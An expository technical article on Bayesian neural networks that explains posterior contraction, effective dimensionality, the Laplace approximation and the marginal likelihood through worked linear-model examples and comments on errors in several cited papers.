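# Posterior contraction, effective dimensionality and model selection in Bayesian neural networks

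## What a Bayesian neural network infers from data

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution starts broad and narrows as data come in. This narrowing, called posterior contraction, is usually very uneven. The data constrain some combinations of weights tightly and leave others about as uncertain as before. The subject took much of its present form in the early 1990s, when *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991) described both a measure of how many parameters the data determine and a way to compare network architectures by their probability. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) revived the measure in deep learning and applied it to modern networks, which often have many more weights than data points.

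### A network as a function of its weights

A neural network is a formula that turns an input into an output, and training adjusts the weights in the formula. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) has about the smallest example that is still interesting, with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of the two units plus another constant:

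f(x; w) = v₁ tanh(u₁x + b₁) + v₂ tanh(u₂x + b₂) + c

That makes seven adjustable numbers, which form a list, w. (The added constants are properly called "biases", but we count them as weights too.) Each setting of the seven numbers gives one curve. A network with k weights is a single point in a k-dimensional weight space, and training moves that point.

Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights that fits the data. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that another network might have fit just as well, which a single answer doesn't show. In the seven-weight network, swapping the two hidden units, with all their weights, leaves the curve unchanged. So does flipping the signs of u₁, b₁ and v₁ together, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Combining these changes gives eight settings of the weights that produce the same curve. These are harmless because they agree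 at every input, unlike settings that fit the observed points equally well but disagree everywhere else.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference gives a probability to every setting of the weights. A medical example from Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the rule for updating these probabilities. One person in a thousand has an infection, and a test for it is right 80% of the time. If a thousand people are tested, the test will flag, on average, 0.8 infected people and about 200 healthy ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of infection from 0.1% to only about 0.4%, because the updated probability depends on the initial probability as well as the test result.

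For a network, the hypothesis is the whole list of weights w, and the evidence is the data D, made up of n pairs of inputs and outputs. Bayes' rule then reads

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

where the vertical bar means "given". The term p(w) is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data. The usual choice is a Gaussian, the bell curve, centred on zero with the same variance 1/a for every weight. The number a is the prior's precision, so a large a means a narrow prior. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (2024) makes this choice too and observes that virtually all of the long literature it cites does the same. Convenience surely explains part of that, since few people have firm opinions about the 4,000th weight of a network.

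The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed outputs if w were the true weights. For numerical outputs, the standard assumption is that each observation equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise, so weights whose predictions are far from the observations get a very low likelihood. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives, up to scale, the posterior, p(w | D), which is high for networks that fit the data and were reasonably probable beforehand. The denominator, p(D), is the same for every w and serves here only to make the probabilities add up to one.

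To predict the output y at a new input x, a Bayesian network does not rely on its single best setting. It averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The integral is a sum over every possible setting of the weights, in which each network's prediction counts in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Practitioners instead draw some number of settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their predictions. A plain average is correct, because probable settings already turn up more often among the draws. (The formula in Valdenegro-Toro's draft weights each draw by its posterior probability a second time, which is a slip.)

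The predictive distribution combines noise in the data with uncertainty about the model itself. In Valdenegro-Toro's example of measuring a table with a ruler, the readings scatter, and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. Posterior contraction concerns only the uncertainty about the model, which shrinks with more data.

### One weight, worked through

Suppose the model has a single weight w, and its output is w times x. Let every input equal 1, so that each observation is simply w plus noise. Give the noise variance 1 and the prior variance 1, which makes a equal to 1 as well. Taking logarithms turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola. Apart from a constant, the negative log posterior is therefore

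½w² + ½(y₁ − w)² + … + ½(yₙ − w)²

The first term comes from the prior and each of the others from one data point. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

½(1 + n)w² − (y₁ + … + yₙ)w + constant

This is again a parabola, so the posterior is also Gaussian. In a Gaussian, the number multiplying ½w² is one over the variance, so the posterior variance is 1/(1 + n). The posterior mean is at the bottom of the parabola, where w equals the sum of the observations divided by 1 + n.

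| Data points n | Posterior variance | Standard deviation | Variance lost since the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The posterior precision is the sum of 1 from the prior and 1 from each data point. The first observation halves the variance, from 1 to 0.5, while the ninety observations from the tenth to the ninety-ninth together reduce it by only 0.09. Contraction, measured as the reduction in variance, cannot exceed the prior variance.

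The posterior variance does not depend on the observed values, because the model treats the noise variance as known. Nine observations that agree closely leave the same posterior width as nine that are widely scattered. This is not true of a real network, where the width does depend on the observed values. The noise also limits how precise predictions can be. The variance of a new observation is 1 + 1/(1 + n), which is 1.5, 1.1 and 1.01 for n = 1, 9 and 99, and it stays above 1 however much data the model has.

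### Curvature, and a valley in two weights

Maddox and colleagues mention a degenerate case in which a model's prediction is just the sum of its parameters. With two weights, the model is f = w₁ + w₂. Data can determine the sum but carry no information about how it is divided between the weights. For example, weights of 3 and 1 give a prediction of 4, as do weights of 10 and −6.

The negative log likelihood measures how badly the weights fit the data. Plotted as height above the (w₁, w₂) plane, it forms a long, straight valley. From the valley floor, it rises steeply if both weights grow together, but stays the same if one grows and the other shrinks by the same amount, however large the change.

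The Hessian quantifies this picture. For one weight, the second derivative of a curve measures how quickly its slope changes. The parabola ½hw² has second derivative h, and a large h means a narrow, steep-sided curve. For k weights, the Hessian is a k × k table of second derivatives, where the entry in row i and column j measures how quickly the slope in weight i changes as weight j moves. In the sum model with n data points, all four entries equal n.

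Multiplying a table like this by a vector usually produces a vector that points in a different direction. An eigenvector stays on the same line, and the factor that scales it is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a Hessian are the natural axes of the landscape, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. In the two-weight case, multiplying by (1, 1) gives (2n, 2n), so its eigenvalue is 2n, and multiplying by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so its eigenvalue is zero. With nine data points, the curvature is 18 across the valley and 0 along it.

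Here h_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the negative log likelihood, summed over the data. The Gaussian prior adds curvature a in every direction, so the negative log posterior has curvature h_i + a. A paper that refers to "the Hessian" may mean either the likelihood's or the posterior's. Maddox and colleagues introduce it as the Hessian of the training loss, which they say is often the negative log posterior, but then add the prior's curvature separately when they approximate the posterior. If software averages the loss over the n data points instead of summing it, the eigenvalues it returns are n times too small to compare with a.

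With a = 1 and nine data points, the posterior variance is 1/19, or about 0.05, across the valley and still 1 along it. The variances of w₁ and w₂ individually are both about 0.53. Looking at each weight separately would suggest that the data partly constrain both, when in fact they nearly determine one combination of the weights and do not constrain the other at all. This is why researchers describe directions in weight space rather than individual weights.

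### The Laplace approximation and the marginal likelihood

The posteriors so far have been exactly Gaussian, but the tanh network's is not. Eight settings of its weights give the same curve, so its posterior generally has eight copies of every peak. The Laplace approximation replaces such a posterior with a Gaussian centred at the most probable weights. Its covariance, the many-weight version of a variance, is the inverse Hessian of the negative log posterior, so the variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian is 1/(h_i + a). MacKay derives the approximation in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) by expanding the log posterior around its peak to second order. The approximation is exact in the one-weight and two-weight examples. In a network it describes the neighbourhood of one peak, and how accurately it does so depends on the problem.

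The other quantity that needs a definition is the denominator of Bayes' rule, which goes by the name of marginal likelihood or evidence. For a model M, meaning an architecture together with its prior, it is

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed data given the network's weights, averaged over weights drawn at random from the prior, without any training.

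MacKay separates two levels of inference. At the first, one fits the weights of a given model and can ignore the marginal likelihood. At the second, one compares models, ranking them by marginal likelihood alone if they were equally plausible before the data were seen. A good fit raises the marginal likelihood, while a term called the Occam factor lowers it for flexible models. Two networks with the same architecture but different priors count as different models, so one can also compare choices of a in this way.

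For a network that predicts labels from images, the denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the observed labels given the observed images. This is a single number, but it is hard to compute because it requires an integral over the weights. Valdenegro-Toro instead describes the denominator as the distribution of, for example, all images of a given size, and calls it impossible to compute for that reason. This description overstates the difficulty, or at least misidentifies its source.

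### Uncertain weights and uncertain functions

A neural network is useful for the function its weights define, and a distribution over the weights w implies a distribution over functions, since each draw of w gives one function. Neal (1994) showed that with a Gaussian prior on the weights between hidden units and output, and infinitely many hidden units, the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) also distinguishes weights from functions, treating the error bars on a network's weights and those on its output as separate quantities.

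A wide posterior for a weight means that many values of it are plausible given the data, as *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains, but it does not imply that the predictions are uncertain. Suppose the two weights in the valley example have separate inputs, so that f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and all nine training examples had x₁ = x₂ = 1. At a new input with the same values, the function is w₁ + w₂, and its variance has fallen from 2 under the prior to about 0.11. The large remaining uncertainty along the valley floor does not affect it. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, however, the function is w₁ − w₂, and its variance is still 2. A direction that the training data do not constrain may therefore affect some of the predictions we need or none of them, and which is the case cannot be determined from the training data.

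Three questions arise for networks with thousands or millions of weights: along which directions in weight space the data narrow the posterior, how many such directions there are, and whether that number or the marginal likelihood helps to choose the network that will predict best on new data. Effective dimensionality expresses the number of directions as a soft count. In 1992 MacKay reported a good correlation between the marginal likelihood, or evidence, and generalisation, though only for models "well matched to a problem". That condition matters because someone choosing between models does not usually know which of them meets it.

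## Posterior contraction and effective dimensionality in linear models

In a linear model, the posterior is exactly Gaussian and its width has a simple formula. Summing the contraction over all directions in weight space gives the effective dimensionality, γ. The same formulas hold only approximately for neural networks, and the departures are easier to recognise once the exact case is clear.

### The variance left in each direction

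A linear model is linear in its weights but can be nonlinear in its inputs. It computes k fixed features of the input x, such as x, x² or sin(πx), and predicts a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights. Freezing the hidden layers of a neural network and training only the last one gives a linear model in this sense.

Put the features of the n training inputs into a table Φ, with one row per data point and one column per weight. The model's predictions at the training inputs are then Φw, and the observations y are Φw plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Apart from a constant, the negative log likelihood is

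|y − Φw|² / 2σ²

and its Hessian is

H = ΦᵀΦ / σ²

where Φᵀ is Φ with its rows and columns exchanged. Neither w nor y appears in H. The curvature is therefore the same everywhere in weight space and, as in the one-weight example, does not depend on the observed values.

The Gaussian prior adds a to each eigenvalue h_i, as before, so the posterior variance along each eigenvector is

1 / (h_i + a)

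compared with 1/a under the prior. Dividing one by the other, the fraction of the prior variance that remains is a/(h_i + a), and the fraction that the data remove is

1 − a/(h_i + a) = h_i / (h_i + a)

In the one-weight example with nine data points, h is 9 and a is 1, which gives 0.9, as in the earlier table.

The same fraction also determines the centre of the posterior. MacKay shows that, along each eigenvector, the most probable weight is the best-fitting weight multiplied by h_i/(h_i + a). The estimate is therefore almost equal to the best-fitting weight when the fraction is 0.99, and stays close to zero, the prior mean, when it is 0.01.

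These formulas assume a prior with equal variance in every direction. For any other Gaussian prior, MacKay first rotates and stretches the axes to make the variance equal in every direction, then applies the same formulas. For example, if the prior standard deviation is 10 for one weight and 1 for another, one would measure the first weight in units ten times as large.

### Adding up the fractions

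The effective dimensionality is the sum of these fractions over all k directions:

γ = Σ h_i / (h_i + a)

A direction adds almost 1 to the sum when h_i is much larger than a, almost 0 when h_i is much smaller, and exactly 1/2 when the two are equal, because the data and the prior then supply the same precision. The contribution grows smoothly with h_i, with no threshold at which a direction becomes determined, so γ is a soft count of determined directions and is rarely a whole number.

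γ also measures the loss of variance. Under the prior, the total variance over all directions is k/a. (Adding the variances of the individual weights gives the same total, because rotating the axes does not change it.) Direction i loses a fraction h_i/(h_i + a) of its share, 1/a. Adding up the losses gives

k/a − Σ 1/(h_i + a) = γ/a

Maddox and colleagues define posterior contraction as this drop in total variance and derive the identity in an appendix. When there are more data points than weights, their formula divides by the prior variance where it should multiply, which gives aγ instead of γ/a. The two agree when a is 1. The total posterior variance is (k − γ)/a, so it falls linearly with γ, by 1/a per unit, and is not inversely proportional to γ as they describe.

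For example, a linear model might have a = 1 and four directions with eigenvalues 99, 9, 1 and 0. If the experimenter repeats every measurement until there are ten at each input, every eigenvalue grows tenfold, because the Hessian is a sum over data points.

| Direction | h | Fraction removed | Variance left | h, ten times the data | Fraction removed | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
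| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 990 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | γ = 2.39 | 1.61 | | γ = 2.90 | 1.10 |

The original data reduce the total variance from 4 to 1.61, a drop of 2.39, which equals γ because a is 1. Ten times as much data raises γ only to 2.90 and lowers the variance to 1.10. Most of this further reduction comes from the third direction, which the original data had half determined. Little comes from the first direction, which had almost no variance left.

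With a hundred times the data, γ is 2.99. Repeating the data further brings γ closer to 3, the number of non-zero h_i, but it never reaches 3 because each fraction stays below 1 and the zero eigenvalue stays zero. The gap is the sum of a/(h_i + a) over the non-zero directions. It is 0.61, 0.10 and 0.01 in the three cases, and shrinks roughly as 1/n once the eigenvalues are large. Only new inputs with a different mix of features can give the fourth direction any curvature.

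### When weights outnumber data points

Zero eigenvalues are unavoidable when a model has more weights (k) than data points (n). Maddox and colleagues prove that, in this case, at least k − n mutually perpendicular directions keep their full prior variance, and that moving the weights along them leaves every training prediction unchanged.

Both follow from one equation. Let u be a change to the weights that does not alter any training prediction, so that

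Φu = 0

This is a set of n linear equations in k unknowns. Each equation removes at most one dimension from the space of solutions, so the solutions fill a space of at least k − n dimensions. For any u in that space,

Hu = Φᵀ(Φu) / σ² = 0

so u is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. Putting h_i = 0 into the formula for the posterior variance gives 1/a, the prior variance, which proves the first theorem. The second is immediate, since

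Φ(w + u) = Φw + Φu = Φw

The step u can have any length. Conversely, if Hu = 0, then uᵀHu = |Φu|²/σ² = 0, so Φu = 0. In a linear model, the flat directions of the Hessian are therefore exactly the parameter changes that leave every training prediction unchanged. There are more than k − n independent flat directions if some data points repeat the features of others, as in the valley example, where nine data points with identical inputs determined only one direction.

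It follows that γ cannot exceed the smaller of n and k. A linear model with a million weights and a thousand data points has an effective dimensionality below 1,000, and its posterior is as wide as its prior in at least 999,000 directions.

The result also holds without Gaussian noise, both for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and for other generalised linear models. The weights w can be split into a part u along the flat directions and a part v perpendicular to them. A Gaussian prior with the same variance in every direction makes u and v independent. The likelihood depends on the weights only through Φw, which equals Φv, so the data change the distribution of v but not that of u. (Maddox and colleagues reach the same result by rotating the features instead.) The posterior for v is no longer Gaussian, and γ becomes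 an approximation, but the posterior still equals the prior exactly along the k − n flat directions.

The second theorem covers only predictions at the training inputs, so moving along a flat direction can still change predictions at other inputs, as in the valley with separate inputs. Maddox and colleagues plotted a regression with sinusoidal features in which moving along flat directions left predictions nearly unchanged at test inputs too. The theorem doesn't imply this result, which may not hold for other features or inputs.

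They also tracked contraction as data accumulated, in a regression with 200 features made of sines and cosines of increasing frequency. They drew the true weights from a prior with variance 1, generated 500 observations and added them one at a time in random order. After each addition they computed an effective dimensionality for the posterior covariance. This uses the same kind of sum, but with the posterior variances s_i in place of the curvatures and, in their case, the constant 5 in place of a:

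Σ s_i / (s_i + 5)

Wide directions now contribute most to the sum, so it is roughly the number of undetermined directions. According to the paper's text, this sum fell linearly at first and then slowly approached zero, while the effective dimensionality of the Hessian rose towards a limit. In the figure caption, both trends are reversed.

The derivation supports the text. New data can only add curvature, so the posterior variances can only fall, and the sum falls with them. Before any data, each of the 200 directions has variance 1 and adds 1/(1 + 5) to the sum, for a total of about 33. A single data point can remove at most one sixth, and it comes close to that when it pins down a direction that the earlier points had left alone. This explains the straight line over roughly the first 200 points. Later points have no untouched directions to work on and can only sharpen what is already there.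 (The text places the bend where the model "becomes overparameterized", but the model has more weights than data points before the bend, not after it.)

Maddox and colleagues also give an exact relation between the two kinds of count. For a direction with variance s, and so with precision 1/s, and for any positive constant z,

s/(s + 1/z) + (1/s)/(1/s + z) = 1

The effective dimensionalities of the covariance and its inverse add up to k if the two constants are reciprocals of each other, so when one dimensionality rises, the other must fall.

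### The same number from the deviance

The formula for γ requires the eigenvalues of a Hessian. There is another way to get the same number, which needs only draws from the posterior. It uses the deviance, defined as minus twice the log likelihood:

dev(w) = −2 log p(D | w)

In *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit*, Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002) sought a way to compare hierarchical models, in which it is often unclear what should count as a parameter. They defined the effective number of parameters as the posterior mean of the deviance minus the deviance at the posterior mean of the parameters. A lower deviance means a better fit, so this number is large when typical draws from the posterior fit much worse than the posterior mean does.

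In a linear model this equals γ. Write a draw from the posterior as m + d, where m is the mean and d the deviation from it. The log likelihood is quadratic in the weights, so

dev(m + d) = dev(m) + (a term proportional to d) + dᵀHd

The middle term averages to zero because d does. Along eigenvector i, the last term is h_i times the squared deviation, whose average is the posterior variance, 1/(h_i + a). The average deviance therefore exceeds the deviance at the mean by

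Σ h_i × 1/(h_i + a) = γ

With one weight and nine data points, this is again 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) interprets the formula as counting each parameter by the fraction of the information about it that comes from the likelihood rather than the prior. With information measured as precision, this fraction is h_i / (h_i + a).

Green (2002), in *Contribution to discussion of paper*, reached the count from the side of the predictions. In a Gaussian model it is the posterior variance of the noise-free signal, measured in units of the noise variance and added up over the data points. For a linear model with equal noise throughout, the total variance of the function at the training inputs is thus σ²γ. The valley example bears this out. The function's variance there was 2/19 at each of nine identical inputs, and nine times 2/19 is 18/19, which is also h/(h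 + a) for h = 18. So γ describes uncertainty about the function as well as about the weights, although only at inputs where there are data. (Maddox and colleagues give a formula for contraction in function space that disagrees with this, because of a misplaced factor in its last step.)

Kunz, Trotta and Parkinson use the deviance version in *Measuring the effective complexity of cosmological models*. For a linear model, they write the count as a sum of 1/(1 + r_i²), where r_i is the width of the likelihood in direction i divided by the width of the prior. This sum equals γ, since r_i² = a/h_i. They estimated the count from posterior samples for models of the early universe, using measurements that included maps from the WMAP satellite. For one model with six parameters, the count was 5.5 with the satellite's first year of data and reached its maximum of 6.0 with three years.

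The deviance count is convenient because many fitting programs already produce posterior samples, but it relies heavily on the posterior mean being a sensible summary. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that the count equals k for linear models with flat priors, and that it can be negative when the posterior mean is far from the posterior's peak. Kunz and colleagues had a milder problem when they let the curvature of space vary. The posterior was no longer Gaussian and the mean represented it badly, so they used the average of the deviances at the mean and the peak. Even then, the count for one six-parameter model was 6.4, with a statistical error of 0.3, whereas γ in a linear model cannot exceed the number of parameters.

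This definition can fail badly for the seven-weight tanh network. Flipping the signs of u₁, b₁ and v₁ changes neither the curve nor the prior probability, so all three weights average to zero in the exact posterior. The same is true of the second hidden unit, so at the mean weights the network is a flat line, f = c. If the data follow any pronounced curve, that line fits far worse than a typical draw, and the "effective number of parameters" is a large negative number. One could restrict the samples to a single peak, much as the Laplace approximation does. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) describes an alternative definition, proposed by Plummer in 2008, that does not use the mean weights. It measures how much better the model would predict a repeat of each observation if that repeat were already among the data.

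### Good measurements and fitted noise

Effective dimensionality is older than Bayesian neural networks. Maddox and colleagues trace it to Cleveland's 1979 work on fitting smooth curves, and credit Gull with its first Bayesian use, in 1989, for reconstructing images. Gull and Skilling (1999), in *Quantified Maximum Entropy MemSys5 Users' Manual*, describe software that infers an image from blurred and noisy data, and they interpret the sum as the number of "good" measurements. An eigenvalue well above the prior's constant represents an accurate independent measurement, while one well below it represents a measurement too poor to add much.

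Gull and Skilling's manual has an example of an "image" with two cells, of brightness b₁ and b₂. One measurement gives 0.56b₁ + 0.83b₂ = 5.32, with an error of 0.48, and the other gives 0.83b₁ − 0.56b₂ = 4.24, with an error of 2. The two combinations are perpendicular, so they are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvatures are one over the squared errors, about 4.3 and 0.25. They use a prior based on entropy, for which the formula is approximate. With a Gaussian prior and a = 1 instead, the fractions are 0.81 and 0.20, so the two measurements amount to about one good measurement.

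MacKay, who credits the framework to Gull and Skilling, applied the count to neural networks and renamed it the number of good parameter measurements. Counting parameters instead of measurements gives the same number, since ΦᵀΦ and ΦΦᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. MacKay used γ partly to estimate the noise level. A weight that the data determine inevitably fits some of the noise along with the signal, which typically reduces the total squared error by one noise variance. An estimate of the noise variance should therefore divide the total squared error by n − γ. Dividing by n ignores the fitted noise, while dividing by n − k assumes that every weight fitted noise, including those the data leave undetermined. MacKay also used γ to choose a, by maximising the marginal likelihood.

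Moody, in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, came to a similar quantity at about the same time without a prior distribution, by studying how far training error understates test error. The calculation covers networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and gives approximately

expected test error = expected training error + 2σ²p_eff / n

where p_eff is the effective number of parameters. For a linear model with a squared penalty, p_eff is exactly γ, with aσ² as the strength of the penalty. The reason is that each prediction depends partly on the observation at the same input. If y_j rises by one unit, the fitted value at x_j rises by some fraction of a unit, and these fractions add up to γ. Whatever noise the fit has absorbed makes the training error look better than it should, and it makes predictions of fresh observations worse.

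If the true weights really come from the prior, both errors have simple averages:

- The mean squared training error is σ²(1 − γ/n).
- The mean squared error on fresh observations at the same inputs is σ²(1 + γ/n).

Maddox and colleagues restate the second of these from Dobriban and Wager's work on ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty. With γ = 2.39, a hundred data points and noise variance 1, the errors are about 0.976 and 1.024. Neither formula contains k, the number of weights.

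The fresh observations have to be at the training inputs. This is a serious restriction because the formula leaves out any error that flat directions cause at new inputs. Moody openly uses the error at the training inputs as a stand-in for the true test error, since the distribution of future inputs is usually unknown.

Moody also checked the theory on a nonlinear problem, fitting a sum of three S-shaped functions to noisy data from another such sum, with ten training sets of 50 points each. Moody measured the average gap between training and test error and calculated the parameter count it implied. The full formula for p_eff, which accounts for the model's nonlinearity, agreed with the measured value to within experimental error. The simpler version, which treats the model as linear and uses only eigenvalues, agreed only under very strong weight decay. This was only one small problem, but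 it is an early sign that the exact results of this section do not transfer automatically to networks.

### The count depends on the prior

Every term in γ compares a curvature with a, so there is no such thing as the effective dimensionality of a model and a data set alone. The four directions with h = 99, 9, 1 and 0 give these values:

| Prior precision a | Prior variance 1/a | γ | Share of total variance removed |
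|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.99 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.90 | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.39 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.47 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 15% |

The data are the same in every row. Only the ratio h_i/a enters the formula, so making the prior variance ten times as large raises γ from 2.39 to 2.90, exactly as ten times the data did. Anyone comparing γ between two networks therefore needs to report the a used for each. Rescaling the weights can have a similar effect, so γ also depends on the network's parametrisation.

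"Determined by the data" has no meaning without some statement of what was uncertain beforehand, so this dependence on the prior is not a defect. In an example from Kunz and colleagues, measurements had fixed the total energy density of the universe to within about 0.02, in units where 1 means that space is flat. This was precise for a model that allowed anything between 0 and 2, but useless for theories that predict a value within about 0.00001 of 1. Under those theories, the parameter would add less than a millionth to γ if both widths are treated as Gaussian standard deviations.

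The choice of a has little effect on the contribution of directions that the data determine very well. In the table, the first direction's contribution falls only from 0.99 at a = 1 to 0.91 at a = 10, while the third's falls from 0.50 to 0.09. The value of γ is fairly robust to the choice of a when most eigenvalues are far above or far below a, but small changes in the prior can change γ a lot when many eigenvalues lie close to a.

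Weights that the data do not inform do not affect γ. In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay considers four widgets, each with one noisy measurement, and then adds four unmeasured ones. At the value of a that MacKay finds from the data, 0.124, γ is 3.56 out of a possible four, and it stays at 3.56 with eight widgets because each new parameter has h = 0. MacKay compares this with an alternative method that in effect uses k where γ should be. Under that method, adding the unmeasured widgets raises the estimate of a from 0.145 to 79.2 and reduces the inferred values for the four measured widgets from around 3 to about 0.04, although adding widgets without data should not have this effect.

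A high γ means that the data can determine many parameters, not that the model needs them. Kunz and colleagues generated ten points with very little noise from a polynomial with six coefficients, then fitted polynomials with more and more coefficients. γ rose to about ten, the number of data points. With only four data points, it levelled off at four. In the ten-point case, the marginal likelihood was needed to show that six coefficients were enough.

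A more basic reason why γ cannot be used to judge a linear model is that H does not depend on the outputs. If the inputs, features, noise level and prior are fixed, replacing every observed y with a random number leaves γ unchanged. In a neural network, the curvature does depend on the outputs, through the trained weights, so γ can at least in principle reflect whether the inputs predict the outputs.

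Finally, once the data determine a direction well, γ hardly changes as the precision increases further. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) compares γ with mutual information, the average amount of information that the data provide about the weights. In the linear model, mutual information is the sum of ½ log(1 + h_i/a) over directions, and its derivative with respect to the log prior variance is γ/2. For the direction with h = 99 and a = 1, ten times the data raises the contribution to γ from 0.99 to 0.999, or less than 1%. The mutual information for the same direction rises by half, from 2.30 to 3.45 nats, and continues to grow with log n. Mutual information measures the contraction in volume, which is the form of contraction that enters the marginal likelihood.

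## The marginal likelihood and the cost of contraction

The marginal likelihood depends on the same eigenvalues h_i as γ, but through the volume lost as the prior contracts to the posterior, rather than the variance lost. Both have exact formulas in a linear model, so we can compare them without approximation.

### Fit minus lost volume

Anyone who already has the posterior can find the marginal likelihood without integrating over the weights, because Bayes' rule rearranges to

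p(D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(w | D)

The left-hand side does not contain w, so the right-hand side has the same value for every w. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, insert the most probable weights, ŵ, and take logarithms. This splits the log evidence exactly into a fit and a penalty, which they call flexibility:

ln p(D) = ln p(D | ŵ) − ln [p(ŵ | D) / p(ŵ)]

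The penalty is the logarithm of the factor by which the density at ŵ rises from prior to posterior. A narrower distribution has a higher peak, so contraction increases the penalty.

In a linear model both densities are Gaussian. Along eigenvector i, the posterior density at its peak is √((h_i + a)/2π), and the prior density at the same place is √(a/2π) times exp(−aŵ_i²/2). The factors of 2π cancel, which leaves

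ln p(D) = ln p(D | ŵ) − (a/2)|ŵ|² − ½ Σ ln(1 + h_i/a)

The first term is the fit. The second is a penalty for weights far from zero, where the prior density is low. The third is the cost of contraction, or volume term. In direction i, the standard deviation falls from 1/√a in the prior to 1/√(h_i + a) in the posterior, a factor of 1/√(1 + h_i/a). The product of these factors over all directions is the ratio of the posterior's volume to the prior's, and the volume term is minus the logarithm of that ratio.

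The last two terms together are the logarithm of the Occam factor as MacKay computes it for a Gaussian prior. If the prior is flat over a wide range, the factor is the fraction of the prior's volume that remains in the posterior. Gull introduced the decomposition in 1988 and, according to Fowlie's *It's all in your head* (2026), computed the factor by dividing the marginal likelihood by the maximum likelihood. The result differs slightly from MacKay's whenever the prior pulls ŵ away from the best-fitting weights.

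The costs of contraction below are in nats, for the four directions of the previous section with a = 1. A difference of one nat in log evidence is a factor of e, about 2.72, in the evidence.

| h | Width left | Cost (nats) | h, ten times the data | Width left | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 990 | 0.03 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 90 | 0.10 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
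| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 0.022 | 3.80 | | 0.001 | 6.90 |

With ten times as much data, the cost of contraction nearly doubles, from 3.80 to 6.90 nats, while γ rises only from 2.39 to 2.90. MacKay suggests thinking of a model as a collection of equivalent submodels, of which only one survives when the data arrive. In these terms, the original data left one submodel in about 45, and the larger data set left one in about 1,000.

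The direction with h = 0 does not lower the evidence, and neither would a million more like it. Hergt, Henrot-Versillé and colleagues (2026) explain why this is desirable in *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification*. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background constrain every parameter of the standard cosmological model, but supernova data carry no information about several of them. If unconstrained parameters lowered the evidence, the supernova data would count against the standard model merely because they do not constrain all its parameters.

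The penalty for contraction along a direction is zero only when h is exactly zero. A nearly flat direction has a penalty of about h/2a, and a large network can have many such directions. For example, a million directions with h/a = 0.00001 have a total penalty of 5 nats and add 10 to γ.

### Why predictions pay for the volume

The volume term also has a direct meaning in terms of predictions. The probability of a whole data set is the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) uses this product to describe the marginal likelihood as a score for predicting each data point from the ones before it.

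In the one-weight example, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1, the variance of the first prediction is 2. After one observation it is 3/2, then 4/3, then 5/4. A Gaussian with variance v has a peak lower by a factor of √v than one with variance 1, so each prediction costs ½ ln v compared with a forecaster who knows the weight. For nine observations the variances multiply to

2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × 10/9 = 10

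and the total cost is ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats. This is exactly the volume term for h = 9 and a = 1. The first observation accounts for 0.35 of it and the ninth for only 0.05.

The volume term is therefore the penalty for making the early predictions while the weights were still uncertain. It stays in the total even if later predictions are excellent. This suggests a difficulty in using the marginal likelihood to forecast a trained network's performance, to which the early predictions are irrelevant.

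### The slope, and the BIC penalty

If more data of the same kind arrive, each eigenvalue grows in proportion to n. Write h_i = nc_i, where c_i is the curvature per data point. The derivative of the volume term with respect to ln n is then

½ Σ (nc_i/a) / (1 + nc_i/a) = ½ Σ h_i / (h_i + a) = γ/2

γ is thus twice the rate at which the volume term grows with ln n. In the table, ln n increases by 2.30 and the cost by 3.10, an average slope of 1.35. This lies between the values of γ/2 at the two ends, 1.20 and 1.45.

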